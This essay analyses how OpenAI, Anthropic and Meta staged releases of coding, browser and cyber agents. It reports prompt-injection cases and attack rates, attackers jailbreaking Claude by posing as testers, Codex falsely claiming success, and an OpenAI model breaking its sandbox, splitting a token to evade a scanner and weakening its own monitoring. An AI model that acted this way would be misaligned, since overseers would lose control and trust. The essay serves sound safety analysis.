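The agent therefore runs many commands that nobody watches, often with access to a company's private code. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) lists four risks: users might ask for malicious software, planted text might hijack the agent, the agent might make mistakes, and it might falsely claim to have finished. In early testing, Codex often claimed success on impossible tasks. With more training, it admitted failure in 85% of artificial test cases, up from 15%. OpenAI counted cutting off internet access as a safeguard against malicious users, planted text and mistakes such as wiping a remote database, though it doesn't make an agent more honest.

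Keeping Codex offline was a product decision. The Preparedness Framework did not require it, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had judged that the model behind Codex was below the High threshold in every category.

### An online setup, then offline work

Most software relies on packages written by other people, and its tests won't run until those packages are downloaded. Codex therefore works in two phases. During setup, its sandbox has internet access while it copies the project and installs the packages the user has specified. The system then cuts the connection, and the model starts work.

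Setup may also need secrets, such as a password for a company's private packages. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the system removes these secrets before the agent starts, so a hijacked agent cannot leak them.

Planted instructions can still reach an offline agent through the project's files or packages. In OpenAI's tests the model ignored 98% of such instructions, but some of the attacks were as mild as telling it to print "HACKED!", and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. A hijacked offline agent can't leak the code, but it can add a hidden weakness that the user has to notice in review. AI Engineer's *Safety and security for code-executing agents* (2025) points out that a malicious package added in the sandbox may later run on a company's own systems, with far more access than the agent had.

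### A planted instruction in a bug report

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example of what can happen when its coding agent, Codex, has internet access. A user asks Codex to fix a bug and links to the report on GitHub, where programmers share code and strangers can often report problems. The report looks ordinary, but it includes instructions to run a short script that sends information about the project's latest change to an outside server. Codex runs the script because reproducing the reported problem is a normal part of fixing a bug.

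If internet access is off, Codex can't open the link. Even if the user pastes in the report, the script can't reach the server. With unrestricted access, nothing outside the model blocks either step.

OpenAI also offered settings between these extremes. Users can list the sites Codex may reach, or start from a preset list of sites programmers commonly download from. They can also restrict Codex to the types of request that normally retrieve information. Either limit would stop this script, because its server is not on the preset list and its request is a type meant for sending data.

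In *Codex agent internet access*, Willison (2025) thought the approach sensible but noted that any of the 71 sites on the preset list might offer a way to leak data. GitHub is one of them, so an agent using the list could still read the planted report.

OpenAI was also training its models to recognise suspicious instructions. Days after the change, Fouad Matin, who worked on Codex at OpenAI, argued in his talk *OpenAI on Securing Code-Executing AI Agents* that this was not enough. He said the "most deterministic and authoritative control" was one in the surrounding system, which should block the outgoing request even if the model attempts it.

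### What could OpenAI learn in eighteen days?

OpenAI described the launch as part of its iterative deployment strategy, but there is little public evidence that experience with the offline version shaped the next step. In the Latent Space interview, Josh Ma of the Codex team said OpenAI had cut off internet access because it did not fully understand the effects of "letting loose an agent in its own environment". Its safety tests had gone well, but he thought many risks remained. He already hoped to allow access to certain sites. His colleague Alexander Embiricos said many people had asked for some form of network access.

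So on launch day the team already knew users wanted the feature and roughly how it would work. McKay also wrote in *OpenAI's Codex Gets a Major Upgrade* that developers had requested internet access since the launch. In his announcement, which Willison quotes, Sam Altman mentioned "complex tradeoffs" and told people to read about the risks, but he cited no findings from the first eighteen days, and neither did OpenAI's documentation or Matin's talk.

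An offline trial also couldn't have answered the main safety question, which was how Codex would react to hostile web pages, because the agent never encountered any. The trial could show how often Codex made mistakes and whether people found it useful. OpenAI may have delayed internet access simply because it needed time to finish building the controls.

On the day OpenAI added internet access to Codex, it also opened Codex to anyone paying $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus. Until then, only business customers and individuals on the more expensive Pro plan could use it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Plus, Pro and Team users would get internet access first and Enterprise customers later. If misuse had risen in June, OpenAI would have found it harder to tell whether the new users or internet access was responsible.

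In late June, users complained in an OpenAI developer forum thread titled *Codex missing internet access controls* that the switch had disappeared. Some suspected a bug and others a deliberate change, and they found no explanation from OpenAI. This is too little evidence to conclude that the company had reconsidered giving Codex internet access.

The restriction on internet access had looked temporary, but a year later access was still off by default. Users could turn it on if they accepted the risk. In May, OpenAI (2026) described how its own staff use Codex. The agent can reach expected sites, needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and searches a stored copy of the web instead of live pages.

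### Claude Code ran on the user's own computer

Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, almost three months before cloud Codex. Willison (2025), in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, dates the release to 24 February. In its own post, also titled *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, Anthropic called the tool a limited research preview, meant to teach the company how developers used Claude for coding. The model ran on Anthropic's servers, but developers used the tool from the terminal, where they typed commands on their own computers. It could edit files, run commands and upload finished code to GitHub, so it could reach the internet from the start.

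Anthropic relied mainly on Claude Code's users to prevent accidents. By default, the tool asked for their approval before it ran a command or changed a file, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. People who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. Users could instead set up a sandbox, which took work, or turn off all approval requests, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations.

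In March 2026 Anthropic began testing auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and interrupts only when one looks dangerous, such as a destructive or irreversible one. In August it made auto mode the default for individual subscribers and Team customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of requests, and that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure tested.

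The 97% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because most requests are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. A better measure would be how often people approve harmful requests. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to make the change. Customers using auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, though keener users may have been more likely to adopt it.

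OpenAI now offers a similar automatic reviewer for Codex. The two companies began with different approaches, but both now use software to determine which of an agent's actions a person needs to see.

### Criminals and spies used Claude

Anthropic has published several accounts of people using Claude to break into other organisations' systems. The table shows four of the most serious.

| Reported | Attacker | Targets | Work done by the AI |
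|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | A criminal extorting money | At least 17 organisations | Finding ways in, stealing passwords, choosing data to take, setting ransoms |
| November 2025 | A group Anthropic linked to the Chinese state | About 30 organisations, a handful of them breached | 80–90% of the hands-on work |
| September 2026 | A group Anthropic linked to Russian espionage | More than 20 organisations | Tasks at every stage, including rebuilding malware that security products had detected |
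| September 2026 | A suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters criminal group | A software company and about 200 of its customers | Nearly all of it |

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes the extortion case. The criminal used Claude Code against hospitals and other healthcare providers, emergency services, and government and religious institutions, then threatened to publish their data unless they paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts when it discovered the operation, but does not explain in its announcement how it made the discovery. It then built a classifier and a new detection method to find similar activity sooner.

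Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, a few weeks after publishing that account. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the targets included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. In one example from the full report, Anthropic estimated that Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

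The attackers told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing a client's defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually led it to detect the campaign, after some break-ins had succeeded. It spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banning accounts as it found them.

### How much can outsiders check?

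Anthropic is almost the only source for these accounts, because it alone can see what the attackers asked Claude to do. It inferred the 80–90% share from the volume, speed and pattern of requests, but did not publish the calculation. The day after publication, it corrected its summary, which had said Claude made thousands of requests per second, to say that Claude made thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. Several requests per second is still too fast for a person working by hand, so the correction weakens the claim about scale more than the claim that software was doing most of the work.

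The November report contained no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other companies could check against their own records. Anthropic said it had informed the authorities and, where appropriate, the affected organisations. MITRE, an American nonprofit that catalogues cyberattacks, now lists the campaign, but its entry follows Anthropic's account closely and adds little independent support. MITRE is more cautious about who was responsible. It describes a "likely China nexus", while Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

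Anthropic wrote in the report that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. This makes the report more believable, because a company that only wanted to advertise its model's power would probably have left it out.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) does more to answer the doubts by including technical indicators for the Russian-linked case and connecting part of the operation to a method that Microsoft had described separately in July. The National (2026) nevertheless quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic's claims could not be verified and that the media repeated them without question. The complaint is fair about how much of the work Claude did, but less fair about whether the Russian-linked operation took place.

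### The same method spread in 2026

The 2026 report covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic says the largely autonomous approach it saw in the espionage campaign had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from government services to individuals. CyberScoop highlighted another case from the report, in which Chinese undergraduates ran an operation producing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws.

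The Russian-linked group mainly targeted Ukrainian officials and makers of military drones. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and reached systems holding tens of millions of airline passengers' records.

These are the most notable cases Anthropic found, so we can't tell from them how common such attacks are. A broader set is the 832 accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI to make malware or other attack tools. This set still excludes anyone Anthropic failed to catch.

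### Whom did the restrictions protect?

Network limits and approval requests protect users when their agent makes a mistake or follows a stranger's instructions. In all four cases in the table, the agent did what the attacker controlling it wanted, and the victims were other people. Approval requests don't protect those victims, because the attacker is the one who approves.

For its first eighteen days, cloud Codex restricted malicious users because nobody could connect the agent to the internet while it worked. OpenAI noted that this prevented the agent from carrying out live hacking. On 3 June, OpenAI let customers turn on internet access. Keeping it off by default still protected honest users, but an attacker could turn it on. The main remaining obstacles were the model's training, which led it to refuse 97% of malware requests in OpenAI's larger test, and monitoring for forbidden tasks.

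Keeping cloud Codex offline permanently would probably have prevented little of the harm described here. Attackers already had Claude Code, and Anthropic could not reliably enforce a network block on a computer the attacker controlled. OpenAI had also released a version of Codex for users' own computers in April 2025. An attacker can also connect a model to other software through the lab's API, and Anthropic's 2026 report mentions free attack frameworks that handle much of this integration.

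A lot of misuse doesn't require internet access. One criminal with only basic coding skills used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sold it for $400 to $1,200. An offline agent could have written the same code if neither its training nor the lab's monitoring had stopped it.

Anthropic defends releasing these tools because defenders need the same abilities, and it used Claude to analyse the evidence from the espionage campaign. This is a good argument for giving defenders access, but Claude Code gave them no head start, since everyone admitted to the preview got the same tool. A lab also can't reserve the tool for defenders by asking users what they are doing, since the attackers in this campaign got Claude's help by claiming to be defenders.

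Labs have since tried checking who the user is before allowing advanced security work, but these checks can fail too. One ShinyHunters affiliate stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Vetting the account holder would not have stopped this, because the account belonged to one of the victims.

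## Agents that use browsers, accounts and money

A coding agent mostly changes files, which a programmer can review and undo. An agent that operates a browser can send an email or spend money, and its user may not notice a mistake until afterwards. OpenAI's 2023 browser could read pages but not submit forms, and the company released an agent that could submit them 22 months later.

| Agent | Launch | First users | What it avoided or left to the user | Wider access |
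|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use (Anthropic) | October 2024 | Developers | Avoided posting on social media and using government sites | Open to all developers from the start |
| Operator (OpenAI) | January 2025 | US subscribers paying $200 a month | Refused banking; user typed passwords and card details | July 2025, within ChatGPT agent |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | July 2025 | Paying subscribers outside the EU | Refused banking; user approved purchases | – |
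| Claude for Chrome (Anthropic) | August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | Blocked financial sites; user approved purchases and posts | All Max subscribers in November 2025, every paid plan in December 2025 |
| Atlas agent mode (OpenAI) | October 2025 | Paying subscribers with a Mac | Could not download files or run code | – |
| Muse (Meta) | September 2026 | Anyone in the US | User approved consequential actions | Canada by late October |
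| Dots (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Pro subscribers, from $100 a month | User approved purchases | Plus subscribers in December 2026 |

### Why Anthropic released computer use early

Anthropic's computer use feature let developers have Claude operate a computer. The model looks at a screenshot, counts the pixels to the right button, and moves the cursor there. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reports that Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of computer tasks on which people generally score 70–75%. The next best model of its kind scored 7.7%. During one demonstration, Claude accidentally stopped the screen recording, and the footage was lost. In another, it stopped working on a coding task and looked at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

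Anthropic saw an advantage in releasing the feature while Claude was still at Level 2 of its AI Safety Levels, a scale on which each higher level requires stricter safeguards. Future models might need Level 3 or 4 safeguards because they could contribute to catastrophes, and the ability to operate a computer might make those risks worse. Anthropic preferred to find the feature's problems "before the stakes are too high" rather than add it for the first time to a much more dangerous model. It first applied Level 3 safeguards in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, about seven months after releasing the feature.

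This is a good argument about catastrophic misuse, since a model that fails most ordinary computer tasks would be little help in a complicated attack. It's less convincing about prompt injection, because deleting someone's email takes almost no skill and a weaker model may be easier to fool. According to Sherwood News, Anthropic warned that Claude would sometimes follow commands in a page or image even when they conflicted with the user's instructions.

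Anthropic left most of the precautions against this to developers. But with US elections approaching, it monitored election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites.

### Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 to US subscribers on Pro, its most expensive individual plan. In *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI said it was "starting small" to make the rollout safe and to learn from users, and that it would expand to cheaper plans once it was confident in Operator's "safety and usability at scale".

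According to VentureBeat, Operator worked in a separate browser on OpenAI's computers, so it didn't start with access to every account the user had open. When a site needed a password or card number, the user took over the browser and typed it, and OpenAI did not record what they entered. Operator was supposed to ask for approval before it placed an order or sent an email. On email and financial sites, the user had to watch it work. OpenAI also trained it to decline bank transfers and high-stakes decisions, such as choosing whom to hire, and had a second model look for suspicious behaviour and pause the task.

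Several of these protections depended on Operator behaving as OpenAI had trained it to. If an agent follows instructions planted in the text it reads, it may not ask for approval. The password rule was stronger because the user typed the password while the agent was not viewing the screen.

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent and opened it to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month. The agent could also write research reports, run code with limited network access, and read files from connected services such as Google Drive. The Guardian's *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers* (2025) reported that the agent launched everywhere except the EU.

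OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* lists the larger audience and the code tool as new risks and describes extra safeguards. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent at launch, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. This probably left less personal information for an attacker to steal through planted instructions. An OpenAI spokesperson told Sherwood News that the agent would still ask before buying anything and would refuse banking tasks for now.

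As with Codex the month before, OpenAI added users and abilities at the same time. It treated the launch as High risk in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework. The framework's safeguards therefore dealt with weapons, and OpenAI used product rules to address unwanted purchases and leaked email.

OpenAI's next step was Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, released in October 2025. Anyone with a Mac could use the browser, but only paying subscribers could have the agent operate it. The agent could use sites where the user had already signed in, although users could also run it signed out. OpenAI stopped the agent from downloading files, running code in the browser or installing extensions, and made it pause on sensitive sites, such as banking sites, so that the user could watch.

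### The Claude for Chrome pilot

Anthropic's Chrome extension also works inside the user's own browser. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a test with 1,000 subscribers to Max, the company's most expensive individual plan. Anthropic chose the testers from a waiting list. It asked for people who did not use their computers for anything safety-critical or sensitive, and advised them to avoid financial, legal and medical sites.

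Claude asked before it published anything, made a purchase or shared personal data, and users could choose which sites it could access. Anthropic blocked financial services, adult content and pirated material altogether.

Before the pilot, Anthropic tried to hijack the agent with 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. It ran the tests in an experimental autonomous mode, in which Claude takes most actions without asking. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, a fake email from the user's employer said that a security policy required deleting messages and that no confirmation was needed. Claude deleted the user's emails. With the safeguards, it recognised the message as probable phishing.

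Anthropic also tested four attacks specific to browsers, such as putting instructions in an invisible form field or a tab's title. The safeguards reduced the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to zero.

Willison (2025) called the 11.2% attack success rate "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such agents should be released without completely reliable protection. He noted that Anthropic did not recommend the autonomous mode. The risk in the default mode was probably lower, because a user who read every request carefully would have caught some of the attacks. But one success in nine is very high for an attack that someone can put on a web page, where it can target every agent that visits.

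The 11.2% rate was still an improvement on computer use, which Anthropic had offered to developers for ten months, so Anthropic was more cautious in releasing the safer version. That makes sense if developers are better at isolating an agent from important accounts, but it means the releases didn't simply go from lower to higher risk.

### Better results, and harder tests

In November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers, citing progress against prompt injection. It had tested the agent with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with the new safeguards. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

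Anthropic opened the Claude in Chrome beta to every paid plan in December 2025 and made the browser extension generally available in 2026. Anthropic reports in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* that no attack in the original evaluation succeeds against its newer models, even without the extra safeguards. The company retired that evaluation and began using stronger attacks written by professional testers.

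| Test | Model | Success without extra safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, original cases | Pilot version of Claude | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, automated attacker | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026, professional testers' attacks | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the best safeguards of November 2025 |
| 2026, professional testers' attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
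| 2026, professional testers' attacks | Fable 5 | – | 0.3% |

Anthropic widened access in November 2025, when attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 1.4% of the time in its tests, but the later test found a 16.7% success rate against the same model with the best safeguards of that month. The two tests were set up differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the earlier test greatly understated the risk from skilled attackers. The newest tests, in which no attacks succeeded, could also understate it, and Anthropic describes prompt injection as a moving target.

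The improvement is still real, because Opus 5 resists the same difficult attacks far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic now reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeed less than 0.08% of the time in an internal test similar to November's.

None of these tests can measure how often users encounter attacks. Anthropic monitors real use and adds the attacks it finds to its training library, so the pilot and later releases may have taught it something that laboratory tests could not. It doesn't report how many such attacks it found or whether any customer lost anything. A pilot of 1,000 people is also a poor way to discover what criminals will do, because so few users give them little reason to write attacks. They have more reason when the audience grows, but by then the lab has already decided to expand.

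Anthropic reduced supervision of Claude in Chrome as it widened access. Claude in Chrome can now act without asking for approval each time, and it uses the same mechanism as Claude Code's auto mode to block actions that don't match the user's request. Users can switch back to approving actions themselves. Anthropic had better evidence for this change than for the original autonomous mode, though that evidence comes from the company's own tests.

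### Muse and Dots

Meta released its personal agent, Muse, much faster. It launched Muse in the United States in September with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, 2026). Muse can read email, book travel, fill in forms, negotiate for the user and pay by card, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026).

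Meta relies on technical controls rather than limiting the first release to a small group. Each user's agent and data sit in a separate virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, so that one agent can't reach another. A system called Sentinel, which sits between Muse and the internet, gives Muse temporary permission to read or make changes. It allows low-risk tasks and asks the user before allowing anything consequential. Muse can't see passwords or card numbers, and Meta keeps a record of every action.

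These controls are stronger in principle than training an agent to ask, because Sentinel can stop Muse even if planted text has misled it. Matin recommended this kind of control outside the model for Codex. Other promises depend more on trusting Meta. The company says it keeps conversations away from its advertising systems, but Constantin points out that this is only a policy until it releases a planned version whose contents Meta cannot see.

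OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026. A dot is an agent that has its own computer and takes on continuing tasks, such as watching an internet bill for price rises and looking for a better deal. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users choose which apps to connect and what a dot may do on its own, and that a separate check reviews the dot's actions.

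In November OpenAI began rolling out Wallet, which lets dots pay for things, at first only to adult Pro subscribers in the US. OpenAI says Wallet gives the shop substitute payment details, so neither the shop nor the agent gets the real card details. On 2 December the company opened Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and Wallet to Plus subscribers in the US. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots can now also sign in to websites through a password manager.

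| | Operator, January 2025 | Dots, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting work | User gave it each task | Can look for useful work within the user's goals |
| Signing in | User took over and typed the password | Can sign in through a password manager |
| Paying | User took over and typed the card details | Uses substitute details after the user approves |
| Supervision | User watched it on email and financial sites | Works in the background, with a view where users can stop or redirect it |

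These changes left the approval step for purchases in place. An agent asks to spend money less often than a coding agent asks to run a command, so people may take purchase approvals more seriously than the approvals in Claude Code, where users accepted nearly every request. Substitute card details protect against theft of the card number, but they can't stop a user from approving a purchase from a fraudulent shop.

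A dot can do harm without spending anything, for example by sending a private document to the wrong person. Operator's users had to watch it handle email, but a dot may work while its user is asleep, so the separate check is much more important than it was in 2025.

OpenAI attributed the December expansion to efficiency. Samir Ahmed, who led the work on Dots, told Ortiz that better models had made it possible to offer the agent on cheaper plans. That explains how OpenAI could afford to add users, but it isn't evidence that the agent is safe enough for them. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, notes that OpenAI tested the agent with some Plus subscribers in November, which gave it another chance to find problems. When OpenAI explained the expansion, it did not cite a rate of mistakes or successful attacks from those tests, which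 would have allowed a comparison with Claude in Chrome.

### Is a high price a safety measure?

OpenAI first released both Operator and Dots to subscribers to its most expensive individual plan. A high price reduces the number of users, which limits the damage from an unexpected fault and makes complaints easier to investigate. But it doesn't select for careful or honest users, and it doesn't stop attackers from planting instructions on web pages, since they don't need a subscription to do that.

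The history of Dots fits computing capacity better than safety as the main reason for the price. OpenAI would be expected to lower a price based on capacity when the agent became cheaper to run, and one based on safety after finding and fixing problems. Sam Altman told Ortiz that Dots began with Pro because they needed a lot of computing, and that a limited rollout would also help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. OpenAI then expanded access after Dots became more efficient.

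OpenAI's reasons for limiting access to Operator were more mixed. It had made wider access conditional on safety, but The Decoder reported at launch that the company was also working to make the agent more affordable. The high price probably rationed scarce computing capacity and, as a useful side effect, reduced the safety risk.

Anthropic's pilot had a more deliberate safety limit. Although Max subscribers were already paying for an expensive plan, Anthropic admitted only 1,000 of them and asked for people without sensitive setups. Muse had a free tier from its first day, so a lab can release such an agent without charging a high price first.

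Regulation, as well as price and safety, can delay a release. Ortiz reports that Dots came late to the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland because regulatory approval took longer there.

### OpenAI's staff as the first users

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how staff use of an unreleased model exposed failures that the company's tests had missed. The model, which OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods, had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

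This model often kept trying when it reached the limits of its sandbox, whereas earlier models usually stopped. In an internal evaluation, OpenAI asked it to improve a method for training a small language model and to post the results only on Slack. The model instead followed the public benchmark's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted its work publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in a series of record-breaking entries.

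In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token into disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole string. It openly wrote that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

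OpenAI paused staff access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that evaluates the whole sequence of actions instead of each one separately. The monitor can pause a session and alert the employee, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of past tasks with the new safeguards and restored limited access.

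Iterative deployment worked as intended here. OpenAI was watching a small group and stopped when it found a problem. The same lesson applies to Dots, which also work for long periods on tasks made up of many steps that are each harmless on their own.

The evidence for restoring access is weaker. OpenAI writes that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misbehaviour in the replays but gives no numbers. It judged everything they missed to be low in severity. In one of those cases, the model tried to shut down every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, and failed only because the command timed out. In another, it logged in to other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to reach some belonging to other employees. After several weeks of renewed use, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

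Limiting use to a small group of staff can't contain every mistake. The GitHub post made the method public, and that couldn't be undone. Careful use by staff also doesn't protect against failures at an earlier stage, such as that of the research model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in the same month that OpenAI published this account.

### The published incidents

According to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. It published six of them in September, when it introduced a formal process for reporting such cases. These six involved unreleased models during training and evaluation, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. The models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files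 online.

Four days after the October disclosures, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

The most serious case for an outside organisation was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

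These cases are weak evidence of whether OpenAI released its public agents in the right order. A limit on Plus subscribers can't restrain an unreleased model in a test, and the Medicare breach came three months before Dots launched. OpenAI launched Dots during an eleven-day pause in training its most capable models, which it had imposed after a research model gained limited internet access. The two decisions concerned different systems, so they don't contradict each other. The count of 19 also isn't comparable to the number of accidents among customers, because OpenAI can inspect its own tests much more closely than activity in people's email and shopping accounts.

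The incidents are relevant to how quickly OpenAI can learn from a limited release. Forlini reports that the company classed two of the October cases as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. By comparison, Dots moved from Pro to Plus in nine weeks.

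## Models that find security flaws: vetted defenders before the public

OpenAI and Anthropic chose the first users of their browser agents mostly by price or from a waiting list. For models good at finding security flaws, the companies also check who the users are and what those users protect.

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker can use, for instance to read private files or take over a computer. A defender who finds one writes a patch to fix it, while an attacker writes an exploit to take advantage of it. Both begin by searching the same code for the same mistake, so a model that helps one can help the other.

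OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may have written the code and want to fix it, or may have downloaded it to look for a way into the companies that use it. Even a request for a working exploit can be defensive, because security teams use exploits to confirm that a patch works. A lab would therefore hinder defenders if it refused all such requests and help attackers if it granted them all. Asking users about their intentions doesn't solve this, because attackers can lie, as they did in the Claude Code espionage campaign.

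### Three approaches to differential access

In 2025, policy researchers set out three approaches to differential access. A developer chooses among them by judging how dangerous the model's cyber abilities are, how well a given defender could use the model and keep it secure, and how many other people depend on that defender.

| Approach | When the researchers recommend it | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
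| Promote Access | Lower-risk abilities, such as those that open-weight models already have | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders |
| Manage Access | Medium- and higher-risk abilities | Vetted defenders, in tiers; the public gets a version with safeguards |
| Deny by Default | Abilities that could give a criminal group the skills of a nation state, or reveal flaws too fast for software makers to handle | A few carefully vetted defenders |

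Even Deny by Default gives some defenders access. Attackers may steal a powerful model or build their own, and defenders who have never had access to one would then be unprepared. Under the stricter approaches, vetting takes time and favours well-funded organisations over schools, clinics and water companies. The researchers therefore suggest starting with defenders whose work protects many others, such as the makers of operating systems and security products.

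OpenAI's programme resembles Manage Access. Anthropic started close to Deny by Default and loosened its restrictions over the next six months.

| Release in 2026 | Who was admitted | What it unlocked | What stayed blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Cyber, February | People who proved their identity; invited teams | Fewer refusals for security work | Stealing data, making malware, unauthorised testing |
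| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Finding flaws, testing programs, simulating attacks | All use by the general public |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, April | Vetted security companies, organisations and researchers | Analysing programs without their source code | Possibly, use that leaves OpenAI no records |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, May | Defenders of critical infrastructure | Running exploits against live systems with permission | Attacks on other people's systems |

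### OpenAI gave vetted users fewer restrictions

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 for users of GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity and the first it had trained directly to identify software flaws. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and used classifiers to look for suspicious activity. Users who proved their identity faced fewer of these barriers. According to Willison (2026), they proved it with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed.

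An identity check can't reveal what someone plans to do. It probably deters casual abusers, who risk being traced, more than it deters spies with false papers.

In April, OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. The model could analyse compiled programs, the form in which companies usually sell software, without the source code. Defenders need this to examine suspicious files, but attackers can use it to look for flaws in commercial products. OpenAI warned that it might restrict access for customers whose activity it could not see, such as those whose contracts bar it from keeping their data. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* reports that US government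 agencies did not have access at first, though OpenAI was discussing it with them.

On 7 May OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access using a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw and offered to help detect affected software instead. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server, but would not run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the live attack and used it successfully against a test service.

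At this level, whether something is a security test or a crime depends on whether the website's owner agreed to it, which the model can't easily check. OpenAI therefore relied on stronger verification, limits on approved uses and monitoring for misuse. From June, individuals with access to its most permissive models also had to use a phishing-resistant login method. This guards against the theft of a vetted user's account, similar to how a ShinyHunters affiliate had stolen a company's access key.

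OpenAI released each model to the public before it gave defenders the more permissive version. According to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*, GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March, 40 days before GPT-5.4-Cyber. GPT-5.5 came out two weeks before GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI said GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more willing to help with security tasks and was not meant to be much more capable. Vetted defenders got fewer refusals but no head start, so their advantage over attackers lasts only while the public model's safeguards hold.

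### Anthropic withheld the model itself

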